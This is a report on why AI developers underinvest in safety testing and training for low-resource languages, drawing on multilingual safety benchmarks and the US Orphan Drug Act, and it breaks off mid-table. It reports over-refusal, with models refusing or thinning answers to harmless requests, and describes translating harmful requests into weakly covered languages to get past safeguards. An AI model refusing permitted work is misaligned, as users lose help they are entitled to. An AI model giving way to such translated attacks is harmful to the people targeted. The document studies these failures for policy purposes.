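# Incentives for AI developers to provide safety coverage in commercially neglected languages

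## Why safety work follows the market for a language

Safety coverage is the safety training, testing, filtering and incident handling that an AI developer provides in a given language. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can hold a conversation in hundreds of languages, mostly because the web text used to train them happens to include those languages. Safety coverage takes deliberate work, which developers concentrate on English and a small group of other languages. People who use the same chatbots in Hausa or Burmese may be using a product that no speaker of their language has ever checked.

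*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap to scarce data, uneven access to computing power and weak economic incentives. Weak incentives also lead drug companies to invest little in diseases that are rare or that mainly afflict poor people. Since the 1980s, governments and donors have tried to change this with exclusive selling rights, tradable vouchers, purchase commitments and testing requirements, and researchers have had decades to evaluate some of these schemes. Nothing comparable exists yet for multilingual AI safety, so the medical record is the nearest thing to evidence of how AI developers would respond to payments or requirements.

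### The parts of safety coverage and what they cost

Safety work in a language starts with deciding what counts as harmful in a particular place, and then creating data. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) did both for ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Wolof. They drew up ten categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, an English-language benchmark and African policy papers. A language model then wrote about 500 short scenarios for each language's home country, such as a fraud that exploits a refugee crisis, and two harmless and two harmful requests for each scenario. They used machine translation to translate the requests, along with model answers, from English into the African language.

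Native speakers checked each stage. For each of the ten languages, three annotators working under a coordinator judged whether the scenarios were realistic, labeled the requests as safe or unsafe, and corrected the translations. The team also included three senior annotators and two assistants. The annotators accepted about 99 percent or more of the scenarios as plausible in nine of the languages and 85 percent in Wolof, which has the least web text of the ten.

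Training comes next, usually as supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate sample answers, followed by preference optimization, where it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers (Yoon, Park and Ritter, *Who Pays More for Safety?*, 2026). Some of what a model learns in English carries over to other languages (cross-lingual transfer), but the literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) concludes that safety training does not transfer reliably. Including those languages in the safety training can work well. When Peppin and colleagues' laboratory, Cohere Labs, taught its Aya 101 model to refuse harmful requests by imitating a teacher model, human experts counted 78 to 89 percent fewer harmful answers to adversarial prompts.

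Most developers also run filters, smaller models that read a request or an answer and block the dangerous ones. A filter needs training data in each language too. *PolyGuard* (2025) introduced a filter that covers 17 languages.

Testers have to look for two opposite failures. A model may answer harmful requests, or it may refuse harmless ones, which is called over-refusal and can make a model look safe while making it useless. Yoon and colleagues compared four open models, now a generation or more old, with copies altered to remove the tendency to refuse. On harmless questions that merely sounded sensitive, safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. Often the model gave a thinner answer instead of refusing, so a tester who counts only refusals would miss much of the loss. Native speakers can grade such answers. An automated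 judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers, is far cheaper but less reliable in languages with little data.

Incident handling starts after release. Someone has to receive a complaint in the language, understand it, reproduce the failure and report it to engineers who can change the filter or the training data. New slang and new scams appear after any test set is finished, so this work has no end date.

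Developers pay some of these costs once per language, to define the local harms, find and train annotators, and build the first training and test sets. They pay others with every model release, because each new model needs safety training, testing and human grading again. Most importantly for incentives, hardly any of the cost, apart from incident handling, depends on how many people speak the language. A test set for a language with 800,000 speakers takes as many hours of native-speaker work as one for a language with 80 million, and native speakers of the smaller language are probably harder to find.

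Published budgets give only a rough idea of what safety coverage costs. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) employed 50 annotators across seven Southeast Asian languages at $18 an hour, and *PolyGuard* paid 191 online workers $12 an hour to check translations and labels. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), which deals with factual errors rather than safety, reports costs of about $77 per language for machine-generated test data and $4,581 in total for human annotation. These figures all come from single research data sets. Developers do not seem to have published the yearly cost of fully covering one language, including salaried staff and tests of several releases.

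Automation may be bringing the one-time costs down quickly. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) calls recruiting native speakers for this work "costly and slow" and replaces most of it with a template method. A model removes the harmful words from an English request, translates the harmless frame that remains, and fills the gaps with harmful or harmless terms in the target language, including local groups and events. This produced more than a million prompts in 44 languages. After training on them, one open model, Olmo-3-7B, answered 4.3 percent of harmful requests in a multilingual test, down from 21.5 percent. Across the models trained in the study, safety improved nearly as much in languages absent from the training data as in those it included.

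The same training raised Olmo's refusal rate on harmless requests from 2.7 to 28.4 percent, and a second round of training lowered it only to 19.8 percent. Safety experts who spoke the languages reviewed a sample and agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 percent of the "harmless" ones. Their review covered 11 languages, with one or two raters for each. Cheap data therefore does little to reduce the main expense, which is paying people who can judge the results.

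### Low-resource and commercially neglected languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labeled data, however many people speak it. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) gives Swahili and Burmese as examples and adds that the existing data is often poor. A commercially neglected language is one whose expected revenue does not repay the cost of safety coverage. Many widely spoken languages are both low-resource and commercially neglected.

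Hausa has about 77 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria and Niger. In MADLAD, a large collection of web text, Azime and colleagues found 630 megabytes of Hausa, which would fit on a compact disc. Amharic, with 57 million speakers, had 509 megabytes; Yoruba, with 46 million, had 239; and Oromo, with 37 million, had 88. Developers do not report revenue by language, so the commercial neglect of these languages is an inference, but low incomes in the countries where they are spoken make it a fairly safe one.

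The number of AI models for a language doesn't always match the size of its market. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii et al., 2026) counts the models for each language on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Latin and Ancient Greek have unusually many because of their academic prestige and copyright-free texts, though neither has much of a market. Several Saami languages of northern Europe have many models for their number of speakers, which the paper attributes to European Union support for minority languages. Wu Chinese has about 80 million speakers but only ten models. Its speakers are hardly a poor market, but most of them can write to a chatbot in Mandarin, so a developer loses little by ignoring Wu.

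The number of people who speak a language is a weak guide to how much effort it receives. Among languages with at least one model, speaker numbers explain about 30 percent of the variation in the number of models in Occhini and colleagues' data. On the fitted line, a language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models. Nigerian Pidgin, with some 85 million speakers, has ten models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with 31 million.

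The wealth of a language's users seems to predict the attention it gets better than their number does. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) compared the two and found that users' combined GDP was clearly the better predictor of how many research papers dealt with a language. Both studies are indirect evidence, because shared models and conference papers come from universities and volunteers as well as companies, and neither count isolates safety work.

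### Why developers underinvest

The plainest reason is low revenue. According to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*, almost 90 percent of those users live outside the United States and Canada. OpenAI plans to earn money from users who don't pay through advertising, but advertisers pay to reach people with money to spend. The social network Pinterest earns about 36 times as much per user in the United States ($7.64) as elsewhere ($0.21). Users who bring in less can also cost more to serve. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and Peppin and colleagues cite 2023 data in which ChatGPT needed many more tokens for the same content in less common scripts.

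Generative AI use is also lower in developing countries, at 15.4 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in early 2026 compared with 27.5 percent in developed ones, according to Microsoft estimates reported in Arab News' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*. Microsoft also found that better performance in non-European languages was raising use in parts of Asia. This complicates the argument from revenue, because a small market is partly the result of a weak product. A developer that improved its service in Hausa might gain more Hausa customers than it expected. But it would have to invest before knowing whether that growth would come, and improving a model's answers attracts customers more visibly than improving its refusals.

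A second obstacle is that competitors can share the benefit without sharing the cost. Neuwinger and colleagues released their data and code under a permissive license, so any company may now train on them. This helps users but gives whoever pays for such work a poor return. A commercial developer could keep its data private, but then every rival has to pay for the same annotation again, and the same total spending buys less coverage. Rivals would still get some of the benefit, because annotators trained by one company can work for another, and a reputation for safe chatbots in Yoruba helps every company that sells one.

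The last reason is that the people harmed by an unsafe model may not be the developer's customers. One of the harmful requests in *AfriGuard* asks, in Swahili, for a fraudulent email in the name of the United Nations refugee agency in Goma, to collect donations for refugees that the sender will keep. If a model writes that email, the losses fall on the donors and refugees. Economists call such a cost an externality. Even paying users rarely see the danger in time to demand something better, because developers do not usually state which languages they have tested for safety.

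Some of the harm from these gaps falls on developers themselves. An attacker anywhere can translate a dangerous request into a language with weak safeguards, so a gap in Zulu also puts English speakers at risk, and a company worried about weapons or hacking has its own reasons to close it. But those reasons apply only to some harms. Cohere Labs, when building a test set, had annotators separate "global" harms, which people recognize as harmful everywhere, from "local" ones that depend on a particular history or culture. A slur or rumor that could start violence in one district is of no use to an attacker elsewhere, so self-protection gives the developer little reason to look for it.

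### How drug development responds to market size

Economists have a good measurement of how far pharmaceutical innovation follows the market. This is hard to measure because a good drug creates a large market for itself, so a link between sales and new drugs could run in either direction. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the aging of the American population. From surveys, they estimated how much people of each age spent on each of 33 categories of drug. They then held that age pattern fixed and let the population and income of each age group change as they had between 1970 and 2000. As the baby boomers aged, the potential market shrank for drugs that young people take and grew for drugs that middle-aged people take, and no laboratory discovery had caused the shift.

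They then compared these potential markets with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved. A 1 percent increase in potential market size led to about 4 percent more new nongeneric drugs and 4 to 6 percent more drugs with a new active ingredient. These figures are high because they are measured against the potential market. Actual use of a category rose by about 4 percent for every 1 percent of growth in its potential market, so the number of new drugs was roughly proportional to actual market size.

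The result held up when Acemoglu and Linn controlled for public research funding, years of life lost to each disease and earlier trends, but it was weaker in some other checks. When they gave every drug category equal weight, the estimate for new nongeneric drugs fell to 1.8 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Leaving out antibiotics also made the results statistically insignificant.

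The estimates describe the mix of drug research, not its total amount. Growth in the market for one type of drug may draw scientists away from another, so total drug research could respond much less to the size of the whole market. Similarly, a reward for covering Hausa might draw annotators and engineers away from Amharic.

Their theoretical model adds something that the averages hide. In slightly simplified form, yearly research spending z on one type of drug is

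z = max(π − r/δ, 0)

where π is the yearly profit from owning the best drug of that type, r is the interest rate, and δ is the rate at which a dollar of research produces new drugs. A successful drug is worth at most π/r, the value of receiving π every year for ever. A dollar of research therefore returns at most δπ/r. If that is less than one dollar, nobody spends it, and research on the disease is zero rather than merely small. Acemoglu and Linn connect their work to the economist Michael Kremer's argument about malaria, where many people are sick and few can pay.

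Safety coverage should have a similar cutoff, since a developer must pay for the annotators and the test set before the first user benefits. The cutoff may well come at a larger market size than for drugs, because the model assumes that an inventor holds a permanent patent on the whole product, while safety coverage has no patent and accounts for only part of a chatbot's revenue.

Policy can make a product profitable enough for companies to develop. Acemoglu and Linn cite Amy Finkelstein's study of three American policies that made vaccines more profitable: a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, Medicare payment for flu shots, and a fund that insured manufacturers against lawsuits. The number of clinical trials of new vaccines against the diseases covered by these policies rose significantly.

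### Push funding, pull funding and mandates

Push funding pays for effort in advance, through grants and tax credits. A foundation that hires Yoruba speakers to label harmful requests is giving push funding, and it loses its money if the labels prove useless. Pull funding rewards a result, with money or with rights, and leaves the risk of failure with the developer. Examples include prizes and the priority review voucher, which a company earns by winning approval for an eligible drug and can use to get faster review of a different one. Another is the advance market commitment, a binding promise to subsidize purchases of a future product that meets set terms. The funder of any pull scheme has to define success beforehand and be able to measure it, which is hard for safety in a low-resource language.

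A mandate is a legal duty whose cost falls on the developer. It may require a company to test and publish the results, or to reach a safety floor, which is a minimum measured level of safety in a language. If the duty is too expensive, the company can sometimes leave the market, which removes the danger but also deprives its users of the product.

Work is additional if it would not have happened without the incentive. This is the hardest thing to establish about any of these schemes, because an evaluator has to estimate what companies would have done otherwise. Counting approved drugs or covered languages is not enough. Acemoglu and Linn could separate cause from coincidence only because the baby boom was unrelated to advances in chemistry, and most policies cannot be evaluated this way.

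### An invented example

The following figures are invented to illustrate the incentives. A developer offers its chatbot in three languages, A, B and C, with 80 million, 8 million and 0.8 million speakers. Safety coverage costs $1 million a year for each language. Without coverage, the developer earns $0.10 per speaker a year. Coverage adds $0.05 per speaker, because some schools, hospitals and cautious users will pay only for a tested product.

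| Language | Speakers | Yearly revenue without coverage | Revenue that coverage adds | Cost of coverage | Gain or loss from coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 million | $8 million | $4 million | $1 million | +$3 million |
| B | 8 million | $0.8 million | $0.4 million | $1 million | −$0.6 million |
| C | 0.8 million | $0.08 million | $0.04 million | $1 million | −$0.96 million |

The developer covers only A, because coverage pays for itself once a language has 20 million speakers, when five cents per speaker comes to $1 million. It still offers the chatbot in B and C, where it earns $0.8 million and $0.08 million a year, so 8.8 million people get the chatbot without the safety work.

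For simplicity, the example assumes that speakers of all three languages are equally profitable, that work on A does nothing for B, and that the developer has no competitors. Neither the table nor the developer's accounts include the harm that coverage would prevent. For real languages, the assumption of equal profitability matters most. If coverage in A added one cent per speaker instead of five, it would bring in $0.8 million against a cost of $1 million, so a language the size of Hausa would also go uncovered.

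With the original figures, a $1 million grant for coverage in A would fund no additional work, because the developer already makes $3 million a year by providing it. The same grant in B or C would pay for work the developer has no commercial reason to do.

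## A ten-language test of safeguards and the problem of measurement

Anyone who pays for safety coverage in a neglected language, and any regulator who requires it, needs to find out whether it works. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and government institutes from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tried to measure safeguards in ten languages, with Singapore leading. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced the exercise in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, and Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) gave the full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes mainly wanted to improve their test methods and treated the scores as indicative.

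### The joint exercise

Singapore's team tested two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts came from three existing test sets and covered five categories: privacy (148 prompts), intellectual property (100), violent crime (100), non-violent crime (100) and jailbreaking, or attempts to make a model break its own rules (251). The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them.

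A third model automatically judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then judged the same answers, and the published safety rates use the human labels wherever the two disagreed.

On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model is which. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but their results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of those in English. They did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's answers to these prompts were acceptable. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, with English trailing the best language by about 8 percent for one model and 14 percent for the other.

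| Language | Judge and humans disagreed | A finding from the team that graded the language |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Jailbreaking prompts succeeded 63.7% and 33% of the time on the two models, against 26.3% and 23% in English |
| Telugu | 15.0% | One model gave over 75% of its answers in English |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | About two-thirds of answers to jailbreaking prompts were acceptable |
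| Farsi | 8.9% | In 21 of 496 cases, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not |
| French | 8.3% | The average gap with English was about 1% |
| Korean | 6.7% | 98 jailbreaking attempts worked only in Korean and 29 only in English |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 points within a category |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | Unacceptable answers were about as common as in English |
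| Malay | 5% or less | The models sometimes drifted into a similar language |
| English | 5% or less | Judge and humans disagreed most about privacy |

The rows are not strictly comparable. For Cantonese and Farsi, and apparently for Telugu, Canada's team used fewer prompts and left out the jailbreaking set. The judge and humans disagreed most about jailbreaking in every non-English language where it was tested, so leaving it out probably makes the Telugu figure look better than it should next to the Japanese one. Each result also comes from a single run.

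### Automated judges and human graders

In Japanese, all of the judge's mistakes about acceptability made the models look safer. Japan's annotators marked 400 answers from each model to prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property. They found 81 unacceptable answers from the first model, of which the judge caught 41, and 30 from the second, of which it caught 11. The judge never rejected an answer that the annotators accepted. It therefore put the first model's failure rate at about 10 percent instead of 20, and the second's at less than 3 percent instead of 7.5.

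Across languages, the judge's most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In Farsi, it missed refusals unless they came at the very start. It also rejected a Farsi story about a gunslinger with an Afghan name, although it had accepted an English version with a Western name.

The human grades had problems too. A single native speaker graded all the Telugu answers, and another graded all the Farsi ones. Korea used four reviewers, who often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. Japan's team reports that annotators could see the judge's verdict while they worked, which probably inflated their agreement with it.

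*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a stricter check in six African languages. Three native speakers of each language independently marked answers from five models as harmful, refused or off-target. The judge, GPT-4.1, matched the majority label 80 percent of the time in Swahili, 70 in Hausa, 66 in Chichewa, 61 in Yoruba, 58 in Igbo and 57 in Amharic, the only one of the six with a non-Latin script. Newer judges raised the average only slightly, from 65 percent to 70 with Gemini 3.5 and 68 with Claude Opus 5.

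AI judges seem to do better when they only have to call an answer safe or unsafe. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.2 agreed with human graders on that question for 93 to 97 percent of 300 answers in ten languages. But the graders used Google Translate for most languages other than English, Chinese, Thai and Bengali, so they could have missed the same nuances as GPT-5.2.

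### Translated and locally written tests

Most multilingual tests are translated from English, because translation is cheap and lets researchers compare languages on the same prompts. But raw machine translation is often poor. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 45,000 items in 12 languages, built from translated, adapted and locally written material. The researchers sampled a language model's unrevised translations and found errors in 71 percent of those in Bengali and 36 percent of those in Malay. Their revision process cut these rates to 12 and 3 percent.

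A single mistranslated word can spoil a test prompt. In the joint exercise, a request to "forge" someone's handwriting was translated into Malay as a request to "copy" it, which is far less suspicious.

Zhang and colleagues tried to work out how much of the difference between languages comes from translation. They put 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million responses. They then fitted a statistical model of the kind that exam boards use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

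P(safe answer) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general safety and δ is its adjustment for the language. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the overall difficulty of the language, and τ is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The weight α is larger for prompts that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply, and σ converts the result into a probability.

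Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, although serious mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. Native speakers then looked at 30 prompts that had extreme values despite perfect translation and found a cultural problem in 12, such as a reference to an American institution or slur that means little elsewhere.

Better translation would fix some faulty prompts without making the test much more relevant. A translated test can contain only the harms its English-speaking authors thought of, and it may include requests that are harmless locally. For example, the Cantonese annotator, who applied Canadian law, came across a copyright prompt involving T. S. Eliot's poetry, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

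To test the effect of local content, Akinode and colleagues translated 100 harmful English prompts into seven African languages, then made a second version in which native speakers added African places, institutions and people. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to about 3 percent of the plain translations and 11 percent of the adapted prompts. In Swahili, the rate rose from 0 to 11 percent. The adapted prompts were more detailed, so the comparison is not exact.

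The adapted prompts also raised the failure rate in English, from 1 to 7 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 2 to 11 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Part of the weakness therefore lies in how the models handle African subject matter, whatever the language. A developer might be able to reduce that part with English training data about African institutions and conflicts, which would be easier to produce than data in Igbo or Chichewa.

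Some newer tests start from local knowledge. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) covers ten African languages with conversations based on experts' questions. The questions came from 155 experts in six countries, according to Olofsson's *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (2026). Tests of this kind find more local harms, but their scores are harder to compare between languages when the questions differ.

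### Over-refusal and incomprehension

On a test containing only harmful requests, a model that cannot understand the questions scores as well as one that over-refuses. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that a model with no Hausa safety training refused all 500 harmful Hausa prompts, but often failed to engage with the Hausa text at all. An automated judge rated 96.2 percent of those refusals as low quality, and the model was unhelpful on 74.4 percent of harmless prompts.

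Telugu answers in the joint exercise often passed as harmless because they were unrelated to the question. Canada's team suggested that the safest response to most Telugu prompts would have been a statement that the model did not understand the language, but the models rarely gave one.

Akinode and colleagues therefore counted off-target answers separately from refusals. Across 16 models, harmful answers were only slightly more common in African languages (17.2 percent) than in English (15.8 percent). But refusals were less common in African languages (62.7 percent, compared with 78.1 percent in English), and off-target answers were more common (20.1 percent, compared with 6.1 percent). Reporting only the rates of harmful answers would make the models seem almost equally safe in African languages and English.

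Some models behave more safely outside English. Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of their 61 configurations failed most often in English. Most models appear several times among the 22, at different randomness settings, so these seem to represent only six or seven distinct models, four of them versions of Grok. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0 percent of English prompts and 12.3 percent of Bengali ones, and failure to understand the prompts explained very little of the difference. A regulator therefore can't assume that a model is less safe in a language just because the language has little data.

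Faulty prompts can also reward over-refusal. In the test set that Zhang and colleagues used, GPT-5.2 classed 45 of the 315 supposedly harmful prompts as harmless or mostly harmless. One asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, and a model that refused to help would have scored as safe.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports the difference between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, which helps expose over-refusal. In six low-resource languages, models refused an average of 43.9 percent of harmful requests and 9.9 percent of harmless ones, a difference of 34 points. Without Yoruba, the harmless figure drops to 6.5 percent, which implies that models refused about 27 percent of harmless requests in Yoruba. An average over several languages can therefore hide very poor performance in one of them.

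### How quickly a score goes out of date

A safety score applies only to the version of a model that was tested. The joint exercise tested Gemma 2, and Google has since released Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The provider of Grok-3 and Grok-4 withdrew both models while Akinode and colleagues were still testing them, so the Grok-3 results include no Xhosa figures.

Recent papers still cite old scores. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in harmful answers from 1 percent in English to 35 percent in low-resource languages, a result from a 2024 paper on GPT-4. Newer OpenAI models do much better. In the African languages that Akinode and colleagues tested, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 23.5 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 9.3 percent of the time.

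Newer versions of a model are not always safer in every language. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the share of harmful answers fell from 26.1 to 15.4 percent in English but went from 15.6 to 16.6 percent in African languages. Better comprehension can also lead a model to give harmful answers where it previously misunderstood the prompt. On locally written Amharic prompts, Grok-4.3 gave far fewer off-target answers than Grok-3, but its share of harmful answers rose from 13.1 to 18.4 percent.

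The test can also become less reliable over time, since its questions, once public, can end up in developers' training data. Translated tests are especially exposed, because a model trained on the English original has in effect been trained on the translation. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends protecting test sets and regularly replacing the questions.

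### What a payer or regulator could verify today

Only 18 of the 207 safety studies that Lucas and colleagues reviewed meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. Still, the test sets behind the four largest studies above (by Vij, Ning, Akinode and Zhang, each with colleagues) together cover 26 languages. Native speakers have compared an automated judge's grades with their own in 17 of those languages.

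| Available from the four studies | Languages |
|---|---|
| Test prompts and a native speaker's check of an automated judge | Amharic, Bengali, Cantonese, Chichewa, English, Farsi, French, Hausa, Igbo, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu, Thai, Yoruba |
| Test prompts only | Arabic, Czech, Hungarian, Italian, Javanese, Russian, Serbian, Vietnamese, Xhosa |

Regional test sets add more languages. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) covers 12 South Asian languages, and a test set by Azime and colleagues includes Wolof and Oromo. The industry's AILuminate benchmark covers English, French and Chinese, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese planned.

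In the languages of the first row, a payer could measure how often a named version of a model gives harmful answers, refuses harmless requests or misses the point. The judge was checked in these languages but did not always prove reliable. In Amharic, Igbo and Yoruba, the judge, GPT-4.1, was wrong about two times in five, so native speakers would have to grade the answers themselves. That need not cost much. If three people each spent two minutes on every answer to *TukaBench*'s 986 prompts in a language, they would need about 100 hours in total, or roughly $1,800 at the $18 an hour that the Southeast Asian project paid. The estimate covers one version of a model and leaves out recruitment, training and supervision.

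The sample has to be large enough to justify a payment or a penalty. *LSR* (2026), which used 14 prompts per language, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 percent of harmful prompts in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. The drop from English is too large to be chance, but the true Hausa rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 65 percent, a range that includes the results for all four African languages. Repeated runs also matter, because Zhang and colleagues found that models answered the same prompt less consistently in low-resource languages.

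Machine-only tests are cheaper still. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes one that ran on a home computer in about two hours. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 English prompts and to 35 of the 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Because one machine translated the prompts and another graded the answers, a regulator could use such a test to decide where to look more closely, but hardly to decide whether a developer has earned a payment.

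None of these tests covers incident handling or can show that a developer's list of local harms is complete. A payer would have to inspect complaint records to assess incident handling and consult local experts to check the list.

Verification also depends on who controls the test. Kenya's institute graded the Kiswahili answers in the joint exercise and wrote the chapter on them. But it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no record that it had the right to do so. The prompts are now public, so Kenya could rerun them on any open model, but to check a closed model it would need access to the exact version that Kenyans use.

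## The US Orphan Drug Act

Drug companies must prove to a regulator that a drug is safe and effective before they can sell it, so a government that wants to reward new drugs already has a test of success. Nobody yet has such a test for safety coverage in most languages. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 was the first law to add special rewards for rare-disease drugs to the drug approval process, and Japan and the European Union later adopted similar laws. Because the regulator already checks quality, economists who study the Act have mostly asked how much of the rewarded work companies would have done anyway.

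### How the Act works

*Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) reports that companies marketed only ten drugs for rare diseases in the decade before the Act. Some companies had shelved promising drugs, the "orphans" in the Act's name, because they could not patent them or because trials would have cost more than sales could repay.

The 1983 text defined a rare disease as one for which a company had no reasonable hope of recovering its costs from American sales. Companies found this expensive to prove, and few responded. In 1984 Congress added a simpler test of fewer than 200,000 patients in the United States. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger et al., 2019) quotes a government inspector's verdict that the number was "an arbitrary ceiling" derived from estimates for narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. The threshold is still 200,000, although the US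 population has grown by more than 90 million since 1984.

A company first applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for orphan designation of its drug, with evidence that the disease is rare enough. Once it has the designation, it can claim a tax credit for part of its spending on clinical trials (50 percent until the end of 2017 and 25 percent since). It can also apply for research grants, get advice on trial design and avoid the FDA's application fee, which was about $1 million in 2008 according to The Scientist's *The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25*.

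If the FDA approves the drug, the company gets seven years of exclusivity. During that time, the FDA will not approve another company's drug with the same active ingredient for the same use unless that company shows that its version is clinically superior. Other companies can still compete with a different active ingredient.

The tax credit and grants are push funding, and exclusivity is pull funding. The value of exclusivity depends on the drug's patents, because the two run at the same time. Bagley and colleagues cite a count in which exclusivity outlasted all patents for half of the orphan drugs approved from 1985 to 1994, but for only 18 percent of those approved from 2005 to 2014. *Incentives for orphan drug research and development in the United States* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and colleagues, 2008) likewise found that exclusivity added only modestly to the time a drug is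 protected from competition. However, exclusivity may be the only protection available for an old chemical that nobody can patent.

The EU regulation, in force since 2000, relies more heavily on exclusivity. It gives ten years of protection to drugs for diseases that affect no more than 5 in 10,000 people. A drug qualifies only if no satisfactory treatment exists or if it offers patients a significant benefit over existing treatments. Member states set their own tax policy, and only France and the Netherlands added tax credits, according to *R&D and market size* (Gamba, Magazzini and Pertile, 2021).

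### The rise in clinical trials

Yin began with a list of 1,177 uncommon diseases that a patient organization had published shortly after the Act. Of these, 1,023 had fewer than 200,000 American patients throughout the study period, 1981 to 1994. Another 148 were always above that threshold, so their drugs did not qualify. Yin used two trade publications to count new clinical trials for each disease in each year, and compared how the counts changed in the two groups after 1984.

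Comparing the rare diseases with other diseases greatly reduces the Act's estimated effect. Companies started an average of 11 new trials a year for the rare diseases before 1984 and 72 a year afterward, but trials for the 148 other diseases also rose, from 19 a year to 70. Part of this general growth may not be real, because the main trade publication grew thicker every year until 1991 and probably reported more of the trials that took place. Allowing for the general growth, Yin estimates that the Act increased new trials for rare diseases by 68 percent. On that estimate, companies would have started about 43 of the 72 yearly trials without it.

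The 68 percent could be too high, because the baseline is only three years and trials for the rare diseases were already growing faster than trials for the others (from 7 to 16 between 1981 and 1983, compared with 15 to 24). Yin also looked at six diseases, including AIDS, that lost their orphan status when they grew past 200,000 patients. New trials for them fell by 30 percent relative to similar diseases. This is equivalent to orphan status increasing trials by about 43 percent, a smaller but still substantial effect.

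In the first three years, the number of new trials for rare diseases was 182 percent higher than expected from the comparison group, but the effect then fell by more than half. Trials for diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients roughly doubled at first, but the increase shrank considerably in later years. Trials for diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients rose more at first, and only about 30 percent of that increase faded.

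Yin concludes that for most rare diseases, the Act brought a one-time rise in the stock of drugs as companies finished developing existing candidates, and that only the more common rare diseases saw a lasting increase in new work. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008) attributes this difference to the tax credit, which lowers costs but does not raise revenue, and so has less effect where potential revenue is small. However, the evidence for a difference between the two groups is weak. Only nine of the 1,023 diseases had more than 100,000 patients, and Yin's statistical tests could not rule out that both groups responded equally.

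It is clearer that most rare diseases got no new trials. Companies had started trials for 61 of the 1,023 diseases in the three years before the Act took effect, and they started trials for 226 in the eleven years after. The other 797 had no new trial in those eleven years. Even with a subsidy that halves the cost of trials, most of these diseases evidently remained below the cutoff in Acemoglu and Linn's model.

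### Which rare diseases gained

Gamba and colleagues studied a larger set of diseases over a longer period. They matched the orphan designations the FDA granted from 1983 to 2016 with a European database of 5,132 rare diseases. A designation shows that a company has a serious development program, though many designated drugs never reach patients.

| How common the disease is | Number of diseases | Average designations per disease per year |
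|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in a million people | 1,893 | 0.03 |
| 1 to 9 in a million | 205 | 0.13 |
| 1 to 9 in 100,000 | 302 | 0.17 |
| 1 to 5 in 10,000 | 153 | 0.22 |
| Unknown | 2,579 | 0.13 |

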